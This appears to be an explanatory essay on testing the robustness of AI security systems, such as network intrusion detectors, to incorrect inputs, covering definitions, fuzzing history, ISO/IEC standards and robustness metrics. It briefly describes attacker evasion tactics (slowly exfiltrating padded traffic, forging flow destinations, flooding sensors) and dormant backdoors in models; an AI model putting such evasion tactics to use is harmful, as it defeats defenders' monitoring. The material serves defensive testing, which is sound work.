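# Robustness of AI systems to incorrect inputs: what it means and how it is tested in security systems

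## What does it mean for an AI system to be robust to incorrect inputs?

The robustness of an AI system is the degree to which it keeps behaving as expected when its inputs are incorrect. An input is incorrect when it misstates what it should record, either by accident, such as through a failing sensor or a parsing mistake, or because someone altered the data on purpose. Software engineers were testing ordinary programs for this property long before machine learning became common. It matters a good deal in computer security because organisations use AI systems to watch networks, read logs and detect malicious programs, and some of the input comes from the people whose activity the system should flag.

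Suppose a company uses an AI detector to monitor its network. Data crosses the network in small units called packets. A sensor at the edge of the network summarizes the packets of each connection in a record called a flow, which lists how long the connection lasted, how many packets and bytes travelled in each direction, and which service it used. Heavy traffic overwhelms the sensor, and it misses half the packets of one connection. The flow shows four seconds and 21 kilobytes, although the connection lasted nine seconds and moved 46 kilobytes. The detector has to label the connection harmless or malicious from this flow alone, and nothing in the flow marks it as damaged.

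This detector is a classifier, a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories (here two). It uses features, which are individual measured properties of the input, such as the connection's duration or byte count. A learning algorithm, not an engineer, derived the rule that links those features to an attack from training data, a large set of earlier flows that each carried the right label. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), a white paper by engineers and researchers from the aviation, railway and car industries, describes this procedure, called supervised learning, as fitting a function's parameters so that its outputs come as close as possible to the labels.

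The developers test the classifier on test data, which are labelled flows that they kept out of training. Suppose there are 1,000 of these, 100 malicious and 900 harmless, and the classifier flags 95 of the malicious ones and 9 of the harmless ones. Its detection rate, the share of malicious flows that it flags, is 95%. Its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless flows that it flags, is 1%. The developers need both figures because a classifier that flags everything has a perfect detection rate. They then damage the same 1,000 records in the way the overloaded sensor does and run the classifier again. If it now flags only 70 of the malicious flows, its detection rate has dropped by 25 percentage points. The developers could not have found this drop with the first test because it used only clean records.

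### Whose behaviour, and under what errors

Taddeo, McCutcheon and Floridi (2019) define robustness as "the capacity of a system to keep behaving as expected" even when its inputs are erroneous. Their short perspective article, *Trusting artificial intelligence in cybersecurity is a double-edged sword*, uses the word in two ways.

Taddeo and colleagues first apply their definition of robustness to other computer systems that AI helps to improve. A hospital's servers, for instance, become more robust because AI helps their software test itself and repair its own faults. They then list ways of attacking AI itself and conclude that an AI system must continue to behave as expected when an attack perturbs its inputs or its model. In one example, an image-recognition system misidentifies people who wear specially made eyeglasses. If such a system controlled the door to a building, they suggest,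 an intruder might walk in without setting off an alert.

A product could have either property without the other. An AI tool might keep a hospital's servers running when they receive many kinds of bad input, yet go wrong when it receives a garbled log itself. From here on, robustness refers to the AI system itself.

The two passages also differ in wording, which affects what one would test. The definition covers erroneous inputs of any origin, so a lost packet counts as much as a forged one. The later sentence covers only attacks, but it adds that the model itself can go wrong, because an attacker who reaches the training data can change the system's behaviour without touching any later input. According to a third passage, on assessment, measuring an AI system's robustness would require foreseeing the possible erroneous inputs and measuring how far the resulting outputs diverge from the expected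 ones, a task that Taddeo and colleagues think nobody can complete. This formulation is the most useful of the three for a tester because it covers both accidents and malice and names the quantities to compare.

Robustness is also one of the article's "3R", three categories of benefit that AI can bring to security. The other two are response and resilience. Response is a system's capacity to defeat an attack autonomously and refine its strategy based on what succeeded, possibly to the point of launching counter-operations. AI products that generate decoys for attackers are in this category. Resilience is the ability to withstand attacks, and AI adds to it by detecting threats and anomalies and by helping analysts find information. The network detector with the damaged flow therefore contributes to the company's resilience, but how much it contributes depends on its own robustness, which is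 why the two senses are so easy to confuse.

*Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity* (Pupillo, Fantin and colleagues, 2021), a task force report from the Centre for European Policy Studies, also uses the triad to organise its account of AI's uses in security. Taddeo sat on the task force's advisory board and drafted parts of the report, so this is weak evidence that others have independently accepted the scheme. Other fields classify these concepts differently. *Robustness (glossary)* (2025), an entry in SEBoK, a reference work for systems engineers, treats robustness as a basic attribute of resilience, whereas the triad places the two at the same level. Readers therefore have to check which scheme a text uses.

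### The engineering background

The 2019 definition resembles a much older one from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). Its 1990 glossary of software terms (IEEE 610.12) defined robustness as the degree to which a system or component can "function correctly in ...". A joint international vocabulary repeated the definition in 2010, and SEBoK still lists it. Stressful conditions include a full disk or an overloaded processor, but the AI literature has largely concentrated on invalid inputs.

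Shahrokni and Feldt (2012), in *A Systematic Review of Software Robustness*, searched three research databases for work on the subject published since that glossary. Of 9,193 hits, they kept 144 papers. Sixty-eight dealt with verification and validation, mostly testing, and 51 with design and implementation. Only three dealt with requirements, which state beforehand what it means for a system to behave "correctly" when the input is bad. Two bodies of testing work show why so little work on requirements was tolerable for conventional software.

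*An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (Miller, Fredriksen and So, 1989) began after one of the researchers logged on from home over a telephone line during a storm. Noise on the line added stray characters to his commands, and the team was surprised that these crashed basic programs. They then wrote a program called *fuzz*, which produces random characters, and sent streams of up to 100,000 characters into 88 standard programs, such as editors, compilers and mail readers, on several versions of the Unix operating system. Roughly a quarter to a third of the programs on each system crashed or hung (12 of 49 on one IBM machine, 25 of 75 on the Hewlett-Packard ones). The team counted any run that ended normally as a success, regardless of what the program printed.

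The method, now called fuzzing, still finds failures. *Classic Fuzz Command Line*, a course chapter from the University of Wisconsin, records that the team published its tools, inputs and suggested repairs, and repeated the test in 1995 because programs did not seem to have become more reliable. Miller, Zhang and Heymann (2020), in *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing*, ran an updated version on current systems. According to *A new report fuzz testing*, the announcement of that study, 9 of 74 programs (about 12%) still failed on Linux and 15 of 78 (about 19%) on FreeBSD. These systems differ from those tested in 1989, so the figures do not show a clear trend.

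The early study also showed that accidental errors and attacks can expose the same kind of weakness. One of the bugs it found using random noise came from the same careless programming practice that had given the Internet worm, an early self-spreading program, one of its ways into other people's computers. However, a test with random errors will not necessarily find everything an attacker could.

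The Ballista project at Carnegie Mellon University tested operating systems one call at a time, whereas fuzzing sends random input to whole programs. In *Automated Robustness Testing of Off-the-Shelf Software Components*, Kropp, Koopman and Siewiorek (1998) tested 233 calls of POSIX, a standard set of functions that programs use to request files, memory and other services, on ten mature commercial operating systems. They prepared 190 test values for 20 types of data. For an integer, these included 0, 1, −1 and the largest number the machine can hold. Ballista combined the values automatically, so a function for writing to a file might receive a file that was open only for reading. Depending on the system, between 42% and 63% of the functions had at least one robustness problem, and the average failure rate was between 10% and 23% of the tests.

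Ballista needed no description of what each function was for. Kropp and colleagues could do without one because they used an "almost trivial specification": the function doesn't crash and doesn't hang. A watchdog timer and a query to the operating system settle whether it holds. They also graded failures by severity, on a scale whose initials spell CRASH:

- Catastrophic: the whole system crashes or hangs.
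- Restart: the test process hangs.
- Abort: the test process ends abnormally.
- Silent: the process ends without an error code although it should have returned one.
- Hindering: the process returns the wrong error code.

Ballista could detect the first three but not Silent or Hindering failures. Its designers saw no way to detect those at scale without detailed information about every function under test.

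DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, defines robustness much as the IEEE does: how far software can "continue to operate correctly despite abnormal inputs and conditions". According to Delseny and colleagues, the standard requires developers to specify how the software should behave in abnormal cases, including behaviour missing from the original requirements. Reviewers then check that the design and code contain the mechanisms for this behaviour, and testers write cases with invalid values, failed input sources and overflowing timers. This work depends on someone being able to identify which inputs are abnormal.

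### Why a learned model fails silently

It is possible to specify which readings from a temperature probe or a speed sensor are valid, because the device has a physical range. The software can reject a reading outside that range or raise an alarm. Such a specification separates the inputs the program should process from those it should refuse, and it may leave some inputs undefined.

A learned model has no such sorting. Training determines its answer to every input in the right format, including inputs unlike anything in the training data, so it usually returns a verdict rather than an error. If the surrounding software replaces a missing duration with zero, the classifier treats the flow as a connection that lasted no time and labels it on that basis. The process does not abort, and the specification did not promise an error code for this case. In Ballista's terms, nearly every failure of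 a classifier is Silent, a category that Ballista could not detect.

Developers should put conventional checks in front of the model to catch values that are certainly wrong, such as a negative duration or a flow with bytes but no packets. But the damaged flow from the overloaded sensor would pass any such check, because four seconds and 21 kilobytes make a valid record, even though the connection it describes never took place. To notice the error, one has to compare the record with something outside it, such as the packets themselves or a second sensor. Testers can make this comparison easily because they damaged the record themselves and still have the original, which nobody has when the system is in use.

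Delseny and colleagues trace the problem to the use of machine learning for tasks that people cannot specify, such as recognising a pedestrian in an image. If nobody can write down what a pedestrian looks like, nobody can list the images that count as abnormal either. A learning algorithm learns only what its training data contain. The white paper mostly leaves out cyber-attacks, but this part of its argument applies almost unchanged to security, since "malicious" is at least as hard to specify as "pedestrian" and attackers benefit from keeping it that way. The white paper also warns that a high average score on a test set does not show that a model is safe, because the model can still fail on inputs that differ very slightly from ones it handles correctly.

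Definitions written for AI systems tend to drop the word "invalid", perhaps for this reason. arc42, a website that collects definitions of software qualities, quotes the international standard ISO 25059, under which a robust AI system can "maintain its level of functional correctness under any circumstances". The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP, 2022), in a paper on AI in security systems, refers instead to reliable operation "across a range of conditions (including attacks)". The standard's definition is too broad to test as it stands, because no laboratory can produce every circumstance. The GCSP's definition can be tested once somebody specifies the range. Taddeo and colleagues use the phrase "as expected", which similarly requires somebody to have stated the expectation before the test. People must make these choices in every case. As Delseny and colleagues observe, even randomly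 generated perturbations come from a domain that a human analyst defined, and a robustness result depends on that definition.

### Trust and reliance

Taddeo and colleagues want robustness examined because they distinguish between trusting a system and relying on it. Trusting a system means delegating a task to it with little or no control over how it performs the task, while relying on it means keeping some control, including the power to stop it. Trust is justified only if one can estimate how likely the system is to behave as expected and how much one stands to lose if it does not.

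People usually estimate a tool's trustworthiness from its past behaviour. Taddeo and colleagues mainly argue that this record proves little for AI in security, because it does not predict how a system will handle attacks that nobody has yet tried. A system with a backdoor, a hidden association that stays dormant until a chosen trigger appears, has a clean record until it is attacked. Tests with deliberately wrong inputs supply some of the missing evidence, but not all of it. Taddeo and colleagues therefore conclude that trust in such systems is unwarranted. They accept delegating tasks to these systems, provided that operators keep them under control, including by constantly monitoring them against a cloned copy. Pupillo and colleagues repeat this advice to European policymakers, saying that standards should support the reliability of AI and not its trustworthiness.

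The definition of trust here is narrower than the everyday one because it excludes anything that is supervised. Most people would say they trust a colleague whose work they sometimes check. Few security teams leave even a conventional firewall unsupervised, so by this definition they trust almost nothing. Dormant attacks also affect conventional software, because a programmer can hide a malicious routine in it. Taddeo and colleagues consider AI systems distinctive because they are opaque and they learn. If a model finishes learning before it is deployed, like the kind Delseny and colleagues study, there is little worry that it will change its own behaviour in use, but it is still opaque. An engineer can search ordinary code for a missing check that lets a bad value through, but can't find such a fault by reading a classifier's parameters, so most of what anyone learns about its response to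 bad input has to come from testing it with bad input.

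## Which inputs count as incorrect, and what should the system do with them?

Before developers test a detector with bad input, they have to decide which errors to introduce and how the detector should respond. Suppose two engineers test the same network detector. One removes 1% of the packets and accepts a small fall in the detection rate. The other removes 20% and requires every verdict to stay the same. The first engineer calls the detector robust and the second calls it fragile. Both are right, because the phrase "behaves as expected" doesn't specify which errors to test or what response to require.

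The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) put these choices at the start of the process. Their series on testing neural networks, which are learned models built from many simple connected units, begins with an overview, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021). Under the same title, ISO/IEC's second part (2023) covers mathematical proof and ISO/IEC's third part (2025), a draft, covers statistical testing. In the overview's workflow, testers state what has to be robust and how they will measure it before they plan any tests. If the results disappoint, they may change the goals or the metrics, so readers of a test report should check which version of the goals the system met.

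### Where the errors enter

Errors can enter a connection's record while it is being captured, transmitted or processed. During capture, an overloaded sensor can miss packets, or the sensor's clock can run slow. The finished record then goes to the detector, and it may arrive twice, arrive cut short or not arrive. Next, a program parses the record, splitting its text or bytes into fields, and computes the features. If the program reads milliseconds as seconds, every connection seems to last a thousand times too long. If someone sets the sensor's clock back during a connection, subtracting the start time from the end time can give a negative duration.

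These errors follow different patterns, and a test should imitate the pattern of the error it represents. Packet loss tends to happen in busy hours, while a unit mistake in the parser affects every record in the same way. Random noise added to each feature separately resembles neither. The stage at which an error occurs also determines whether engineers can repair it. They can fix a parsing mistake and process the raw records again, but they can't recover packets that the sensor never captured.

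An attacker can deliberately alter the input at any of these points, for instance by flooding the sensor until it drops packets or by sending a malformed field that the parser misreads. Often the attacker changes their own traffic instead, such as by sending stolen files slowly and padding the packets with meaningless bytes. The flow then records the packets accurately but misrepresents the activity behind them, which the detector has to judge, so it counts as an incorrect input here. A tester can compare it with the flow that the same theft would have produced without the disguise.

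Some inputs cause mistakes even though they are correct. Some of these are rare. The company might move 400 gigabytes of archives overnight only once a year, so the detector has hardly ever received such a flow. Others fall outside the system's intended use, such as flows from a factory's control network sent to a detector built for office traffic. Inputs can also change after the training data is collected. *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023), a philosophical paper on robustness in machine learning, describes a model that learns from 2020 data to predict COVID-19 from symptoms. A dry cough and a lost sense of smell were clear signs then but were less common with the variants of 2022, so the model can make a wrong prediction from an accurate 2022 patient record.

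Better sensors and parsers reduce the number of incorrect inputs, but they don't help with the archive transfer or the 2022 patient. For those, developers need new training data or a narrower statement of the system's purpose. Operators often can't tell which kind of case they have, because a flow of 400 gigabytes could be the yearly archive or a parser's unit error.

### Inside and outside the domain of use

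ISO/IEC instead divide the subject by domain of use, the range of inputs and conditions for which the system is intended. Developers describe this domain by listing attributes and their limits. In an example from ISO/IEC's 2023 standard, the domain of a face-capture system might include only faces of at least 40 by 40 pixels, typically with more than 70% of the face visible. For the network detector, the developers might list the services it covers and allow durations from zero to one day and packet loss of up to 5%.

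In ISO/IEC's draft, in-domain robustness concerns special conditions that can arise within these limits, while out-of-distribution robustness concerns inputs or conditions that typically occur outside them. The draft's running example is a speech recogniser for the German spoken in Germany. Background voices, a poor microphone, a damaged audio file and rare words borrowed from English are in-domain difficulties, but Austrian German is outside the domain. Users can learn from tests on Austrian speakers what to expect if they use the recogniser for Austrian German, though such testing does not imply that it was built for that purpose.

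Whether an input is in-domain is a separate question from whether it is correct. The damaged audio file and the English loanword are both in-domain, but only the file is incorrect. The draft also places adversarial inputs in-domain. For the network detector, a flow with 3% packet loss is incorrect and in-domain, a factory flow is correct and outside the domain, and a negative duration is incorrect and outside the domain. A tester has to settle both questions, because the domain determines whether the developers promised anything about an input, and the input's correctness helps determine what a good response would be.

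The draft does not clearly separate in-domain from out-of-distribution inputs. It counts a speaker population that is 80% men as out-of-distribution for a system designed for equal numbers of men and women. Yet its clause on in-domain assessment also defines robustness to distribution shift as performance on data that are statistically different from the training data. A sudden rise in the share of malicious traffic could therefore fall under either heading. Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2022), in *A.I. Robustness*, summarized 380 papers and found that researchers use "distribution shift", "out-of-distribution data" and "data outside the training set" as overlapping terms. Writing down the domain with numerical limits removes much of the doubt. If the developers wrote "up to 5% packet loss", the system should behave as specified at 4%, while at 30% users can expect at most a warning.

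### Target, modifier, domain and tolerance

Freiesleben and Grote offer a general form for such statements. People call a coffee machine robust without adding anything, and the listener understands that it keeps working in most situations. This is too vague for a test. On their analysis, a claim of robustness has four parts: a target that should stay stable, a modifier that changes, a domain of changes to the modifier, and a tolerance for how far the target may move. (Their "domain" covers only the modifier, so it is narrower than the domain of use.) They write the definition as

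$$d_T\bigl(T,\; T \mid do(M=m)\bigr) \le \alpha_T \quad \text{for all } m \in D_M$$

Here $T$ is the target, $M$ the modifier, $D_M$ the domain and $\alpha_T$ the tolerance. The function $d_T$ measures the distance between the target's values before and after the change. The expression $do(M=m)$, from the study of causation, means that someone sets the modifier to $m$ instead of just observing it at that value.

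Take the detection rate of the network detector as the target and packet loss as the modifier. The domain is 0 to 5% loss, and the tolerance is a fall of two percentage points. The developers have 1,000 recorded malicious connections, of which the detector flags 950 when no packets are missing. They then delete packets at random and run it again, with these invented results:

| Packet loss | Connections flagged | Fall in detection rate |
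|---|---|---|
| 0% | 950 | – |
| 1% | 947 | 0.3 points |
| 2% | 942 | 0.8 points |
| 3% | 938 | 1.2 points |
| 4% | 933 | 1.7 points |
| 5% | 924 | 2.6 points |

The detector is not robust by this definition, because the fall at 5% loss exceeds the tolerance. The average fall over the five levels is only about 1.3 points, but the target must stay within the tolerance for every value in the domain. Freiesleben and Grote contrast this with measuring uncertainty, where likely conditions carry more weight than unlikely ones. Even if the network loses 5% of its packets for only one hour a year, the detector still fails the test. Developers who consider this unreasonable should change the domain openly and explain why.

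The word "set" in the definition matters because deliberately changing the packet loss isolates its effect. When the developers delete packets from the same 1,000 connections, they change only the loss. Comparing the detector's record on days with heavy packet loss with its record on other days would not isolate the effect, because heavy loss comes with heavy traffic, and the attacks on those days may be of a different kind.

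The developers have to state that only falls in the detection rate count against the target. A distance treats rises and falls alike, so a three-point improvement would otherwise break a two-point tolerance. They should also decide whether they care about the rate or about individual verdicts. At 1% loss the detector flags three fewer connections. It might have missed three that it flagged before, or missed 40 and flagged 37 that it missed before. The detection rate is the same either way, but an analyst who relies on particular alerts would notice the difference.

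Freiesleben and Grote argue that the size of the tolerance should depend on the use, so a model that supports clinical decisions should have a lower tolerance than one that filters emails from fraudulent academic publishers. Taddeo and colleagues want people to set a similar threshold for how far a deployed system may diverge from its cloned copy, case by case and in proportion to the security risk. They warn that a threshold of zero may make monitoring unworkable and that a very high one would make the system unreliable. They think zero could work for systems that an organisation's suppliers built in-house and trained against simulated attacks, because divergences should then be rare, but their article contains no measurements to support this prediction.

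Nearly every claim of robustness would be false if its domain had no limits. Freiesleben and Grote conclude from the "no free lunch" theorems in learning theory that every model's performance drops under some conditions. In the network example, one such condition is a sensor losing every packet, because there is then no flow to judge.

Their definition gives a yes or a no when all four parts are fixed, and a degree of robustness when one is left open. Under ISO/IEC's 2023 standard, testers can either check whether a variation stays under a threshold or find the largest domain over which the system is stable. At a tolerance of two points, the largest domain this detector passed was 0 to 4% loss, judging by the levels tested. The next section covers how to turn such answers into scores.

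### What should the detector do?

The target in this example was a rate over many connections, but developers must also decide what should happen with a single damaged record. ISO/IEC's draft gives several possibilities. The output might have to stay exactly the same, which the draft calls stability. It might be allowed to change within a limit, which falls under sensitivity. Or the system might have to detect the problem and hand control to an operator. The test then measures whether the system detects a bad input, and the quality of its verdict on that input hardly matters. A detector can also switch to a safe fallback, a simpler procedure that the developers chose beforehand for when they do not trust the main model.

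Consider one malicious connection. An infected laptop copies customer files to a server outside the company in 40 seconds, using 1,500 packets. In this example the flow also lists the destination. The detector gives each flow a score from 0 to 1 and flags anything above 0.5, and this one scores 0.93. The developers write down what they want in four cases:

| What changes | Still malicious? | Expected behaviour |
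|---|---|---|
| The sensor loses one packet | Yes | Same verdict, with a score within 0.05 of the original |
| The duration reads −3 seconds | Yes | No verdict, and an alert to an analyst |
| The byte count is missing | Yes | Fallback to a second model trained without byte counts |
| The laptop sends the files to the company's own backup server, as part of a scheduled backup | No | The verdict changes to harmless |

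A lost packet removes little of the evidence, so the developers can reasonably require the same verdict as if the packet had arrived. The negative duration is different because no real connection could have produced it. The model may well answer "malicious" and be right, but only by luck, since it never learned in training what a negative duration means. A test that counted only correct verdicts would record this as a success, even though the detector failed to do what the developers specified.

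Even without the byte count, the second model should flag this theft if duration, packet count and destination still separate it from ordinary traffic. If they don't, no model can reliably give the right answer from those fields, so the system should refer the connection to a person.

A careless stability test would score the backup case wrongly. The tester has changed the input, but the new flow is a correct record of a harmless connection, so the detector should change its verdict. If it still flags the flow, it is perfectly stable but has raised a false alarm. The size of the change is a poor guide to whether the verdict should change. Changing only the destination field can turn a theft into a backup, while slowing and padding the traffic may change nearly every field and leave the theft intact. ISO/IEC's 2023 standard therefore ties stability to prior knowledge of the expected output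 and recommends it for domains in which the right answer should stay similar.

A detector also can't be expected to catch every incorrect input. Suppose an attacker sends files elsewhere but forges the flow record to show the backup server as the destination. The forged flow could be identical to that of a real backup, so a detector that sees only flows must label both "harmless" or both "malicious", and will be wrong about one of them. As with the flow from the overloaded sensor, only a second source would help, such as the backup server's own log.

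The second possibility, a bounded change, can also have a direction. In one example from ISO/IEC's draft, a tester adds a positive phrase to the end of a text and gives it to a system that judges whether texts are positive or negative. The system's confidence that the text is positive should rise, or at least not fall by more than a set amount. Similarly, if a tester adds more stolen files to the malicious connection, the score should not drop much. This is useful because the tester needs to know only which way the score should move.

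Refusals and fallbacks cause problems of their own, which the specification should limit. Freiesleben and Grote mention a field study in Thailand of a model that had matched certified specialists at diagnosing diabetic eye disease during training. In the clinics, it could not grade many of the images because of poor lighting. Refusing to grade a doubtful image may be better than guessing, but someone else then has to make the diagnosis. In security, an attacker can also exploit refusals, for example by producing malformed records until the analysts stop reading the alerts. If the fallback lets doubtful traffic through, an attacker can get in by damaging a record, and if it blocks that traffic, an attacker may be able to cut off innocent users. The developers have to choose between these risks for each network they protect.

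### Rival definitions and a detector that never raises an alarm

A definition of robustness is incomplete if it counts a detector that labels every flow "harmless" as robust. On the earlier test set of 900 harmless and 100 malicious flows, such a detector has an accuracy (the share of correct verdicts) of 90%. It raises no false alarms but misses every attack. Because it ignores its input, neither packet loss nor disguising an attack changes these results.

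ISO/IEC's overview defines robustness almost as ISO 25059 does, except that the system has to maintain its "level of performance" rather than its functional correctness. A note explains that "any circumstances" is broad so as not to exclude hardware failure and other problems besides bad data. As arc42 points out, "performance" in AI means how well a system does its task, while in software engineering it means how fast the system runs. The always-harmless detector meets this definition because its level of performance never changes. It also passes the procedure in ISO/IEC's draft, in which testers measure performance under expected and unexpected conditions and count the system as robust if the drop is below a threshold, because its drop is zero. Neither the definition nor the threshold requires a system that works, although the draft describes robustness as building on existing performance,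 so it was probably written with a working system in mind.

Stability is a worse definition because it leaves out performance. ISO/IEC's 2023 standard defines it as the extent to which a network's output stays the same when its inputs change, so a network whose output never changes gets the maximum score. Pichler and Tagliaferri (2026), in *Robust Classification in ML*, build a formal logic on a similar idea. They treat each input as a point in a space, and a classification is robust at a point if it also holds throughout some neighbourhood of that point. A sloppily written 5 that a small change would turn into a 3 lies on a border, so its classification is not robust. The always-harmless detector has no borders, so it follows from their definitions that all its classifications are robust. The logic describes where classifications are stable and leaves the modeller to decide where they should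 be, so this result is not a flaw. Such decisions depend on the right answer, as in Pichler and Tagliaferri's example of a modeller who might insist on clear stop signs but accept mistakes on parking signs.

Other accounts treat robustness as a form of generalisation, the ability to do well on data that a model did not see in training. Tocchetti and colleagues found two definitions of generalisation: performance on unseen cases, and having an error on test data close to the error on training data. A detector that labels every flow harmless fails under the first definition, provided that testers check its detection rate as well as its accuracy. It passes under the second when the training and test sets contain the same share of malicious flows. For example, if that share is one in ten, its error is 10% on both sets.

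Freiesleben and Grote distinguish ordinary generalisation, which concerns new data from the same source as the training data, from robustness, which concerns what happens when conditions change. They call generalisation necessary but not sufficient for robustness. If a model performs badly even under its training conditions, they write, "robustness is the least of its problems". This requirement rules out a detector that labels every input harmless, but it comes from their later discussion, not their formal definition. The definition alone would allow such a detector, because its detection rate stays at 0% and a rate that doesn't change is within any tolerance.

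I would therefore not rely on the formula alone. A usable specification also needs a minimum level of performance on clean inputs, measured by more than one figure. A detector that labels every input malicious has a detection rate of 100% at any level of packet loss, so the specification must also limit false alarms. If the system may refuse to decide, the specification must limit refusals too, or a detector that refuses every input could pass.

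### Is robustness one property?

Tocchetti and colleagues call robustness "ill-defined" in the literature they surveyed, and the general definition they report concerns errors in a model's parameters, not in its inputs. Freiesleben and Grote argue that the different kinds of robustness still share a structure, because the same four-part form fits robustness to attacks, to changed conditions and to shifts that a model's own predictions cause. It also fits the robustness of explanations, where the target is the account that a tool gives of a model's decision. They therefore reject the objection that robustness is a vague umbrella term for unrelated phenomena and that any unified theory of it must fail. They do accept that people want robustness for different purposes. For example, an engineer of self-driving cars worries about adversarial attacks, which may be irrelevant to an epidemiologist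 who estimates the spread of a virus.

I think the reply succeeds against the objection as stated, since a shared form is a shared structure, but it is a minimal one. Nearly any claim that one thing stays steady while another changes can be put in this form, and Freiesleben and Grote suggest that it could be useful in other sciences. The form does not imply that the different kinds of robustness have a common cause or remedy. Their survey of defences against adversarial attacks suggests that even one kind may have no common remedy, because the usual defences tend to work only against certain attacks. The result for packet loss is therefore no evidence about how the same detector would treat an attacker who pads their traffic, and the developers would have to test that separately.

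## How is robustness expressed as a number?

After developers have chosen which errors to test and how the system should behave, they still have to choose a score, and that choice can make the same result look minor or severe. Suppose a detector judges 10,000 connections, of which 100 are malicious. On clean records, it catches 95 of the malicious connections and raises 99 false alarms. When the developers corrupt the records and run it again, it catches only 60, with the same number of false alarms.

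| Measure | Clean | Corrupted | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.96% | 98.61% | −0.35 points |
| Detection rate | 95% | 60% | −35 points |
| False-alarm rate | 1% | 1% | 0 |
| Precision | 49% | 38% | −11 points |
| Balanced accuracy | 97% | 79.5% | −17.5 points |

Accuracy hardly changes because 9,900 of the connections are harmless and the detector classifies those as well as before. A detector that labels every connection harmless would reach 99% accuracy on these data, more than this one achieves even on clean records.

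Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. Here it falls from 49% (95 of 194) to 38% (60 of 159). Analysts notice precision because they have to look into every alarm, but it depends on how common attacks are in the test data. If 1,000 of the 10,000 connections were malicious and the detector had the same detection and false-alarm rates, its precision would fall only from 91% to 87%.

Balanced accuracy averages the share of malicious connections that the detector labels correctly with the share of harmless connections it labels correctly, so the rare class counts as much as the common one. Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) used it in *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* to test image classifiers on data whose categories differed in size. Balanced accuracy gives a percentage point of detection rate the same weight as a percentage point of false-alarm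 rate, though on a busy network one extra point of false alarms may mean thousands of wasted checks a day.

### Absolute and relative drop

Let $A_{\text{clean}}$ be any of these scores on clean inputs and $A_{\text{pert}}$ the same score on perturbed ones. The drop can then be absolute or relative:

$$\Delta_{\text{abs}} = A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{pert}}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{rel}} = 1 - \frac{A_{\text{pert}}}{A_{\text{clean}}}$$

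In the example, the detection rate has an absolute drop of 35 points and a relative drop of 37%. The absolute drop means that 35 more of every 100 attacks get through. The relative drop is the share of its original detection rate that the detector has lost. *BRUCE* (Rehman and Shafique, 2026), a benchmark for models that answer science questions about images, uses the relative drop.

Absolute and relative drops can rank detectors differently. If one detector falls from 90% to 80% and another from 40% to 31%, their absolute drops are 10 and 9 points, so the second looks slightly better. But its relative drop is 22.5%, about twice the first one's 11%. Neither figure shows the starting detection rate. The relative change also depends on whether one counts detected or missed attacks. The detector in the table lost 37% of its detections, but it also missed eight times as many attacks (40 instead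 of 5).

### Stability and flip rate

Testers measure stability by running the detector $f$ on each clean input $x_i$ and on its perturbed version $\tilde{x}_i$ and computing the share of verdicts that stay the same:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\bigl[f(\tilde{x}_i) = f(x_i)\bigr]$$

The bracket equals 1 if the two verdicts agree and 0 if they don't. The flip rate is $1 - S$. ISO/IEC describe a test of this type in their draft on statistical methods and require testers to set the acceptable share of failed cases beforehand.

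If corruption made the detector miss 35 attacks it had caught before and changed nothing else, its stability is 99.65% over all connections but 65% over the malicious ones. The table also fits a much less stable detector, because totals can stay equal while individual verdicts change, as in the packet-loss example. If the 99 false alarms in the second run all fell on different harmless connections from those in the first, 233 verdicts would have changed instead of 35.

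Testers can measure stability on unlabelled traffic because the formula does not use the right answers. Koddenbrock and colleagues use the flip rate for this reason, in fields where labels are scarce or expensive. However, if a detector misses an attack both times, its verdict still counts as stable. When labels exist, it is better to report separately how many right verdicts became wrong and how many wrong ones became right.

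Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, measured flips along sequences. They turned each photograph into a series of more than 30 frames, for instance by sliding the picture sideways one pixel at a time, and compared each frame with the one before it. For $m$ sequences of $n$ frames, the flip probability is

$$FP = \frac{1}{m(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=2}^{n} \mathbf{1}\bigl[f(x^{(i)}_j) \ne f(x^{(i)}_{j-1})\bigr]$$

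For random noise, where frames are not built from the previous one, they compared every frame with the clean original instead. Suppose that in a sequence of 31 frames the verdict changes at the tenth and never changes back. Comparing neighbouring frames gives one flip in 30, while comparing with the original gives 22 in 30. Comparing neighbouring frames works well for finding erratic verdicts, but it would be a poor test of a detector against an attacker who adds padding little by little, because the detector could switch to the wrong verdict once, never switch back, and still have an excellent score.

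### The mean corruption error

A test with one error at one strength is narrow, and it lets developers pick an error that suits their model. To prevent this, Hendrycks and Dietterich created a fixed set of errors called ImageNet-C. They applied 15 types of corruption to the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The corruptions fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as compression. Each type has five severities, which makes 75 damaged versions of every photograph. Researchers should not train on these corruptions, and should say so if they do. Earlier work had found that a network trained on one type of blur did not necessarily cope with other types, so a high score after such training might show only that the network had learned to handle the corruptions in the test.

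To combine the 75 results, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide the errors by those of a reference model. They used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. If $E_{s,c}$ is a model's error rate on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, its corruption error and mean corruption error (mCE) are

$$CE_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{ref}}_{s,c}}, \qquad mCE = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15} CE_c$$

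The mean corruption error (mCE) is given as a percentage, and lower is better. AlexNet's mCE is 100 by definition, because the metric divides a model's error on each type of corruption by AlexNet's error on the same type. This division is meant to correct for differences in difficulty, since fog hides an object more than a change of brightness does. ResNet-50, a later and much deeper network, scored 76.7.

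Dividing by the reference model's error also changes how much each corruption counts. Suppose the reference model errs on 80% of foggy images and 25% of brightened ones. One more percentage point of error on foggy images adds 1.25 points to that corruption's score, while one more on brightened images adds 4. The corruptions that the reference model handles best therefore count most, whether or not they are common or harmful in practice. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) reports the unweighted average error over the 15 corruptions beside the mCE, which lets readers see the effect of the division. It also mentions that researchers have used slightly different procedures to produce the corrupted images, so two published mCE values may not be strictly comparable.

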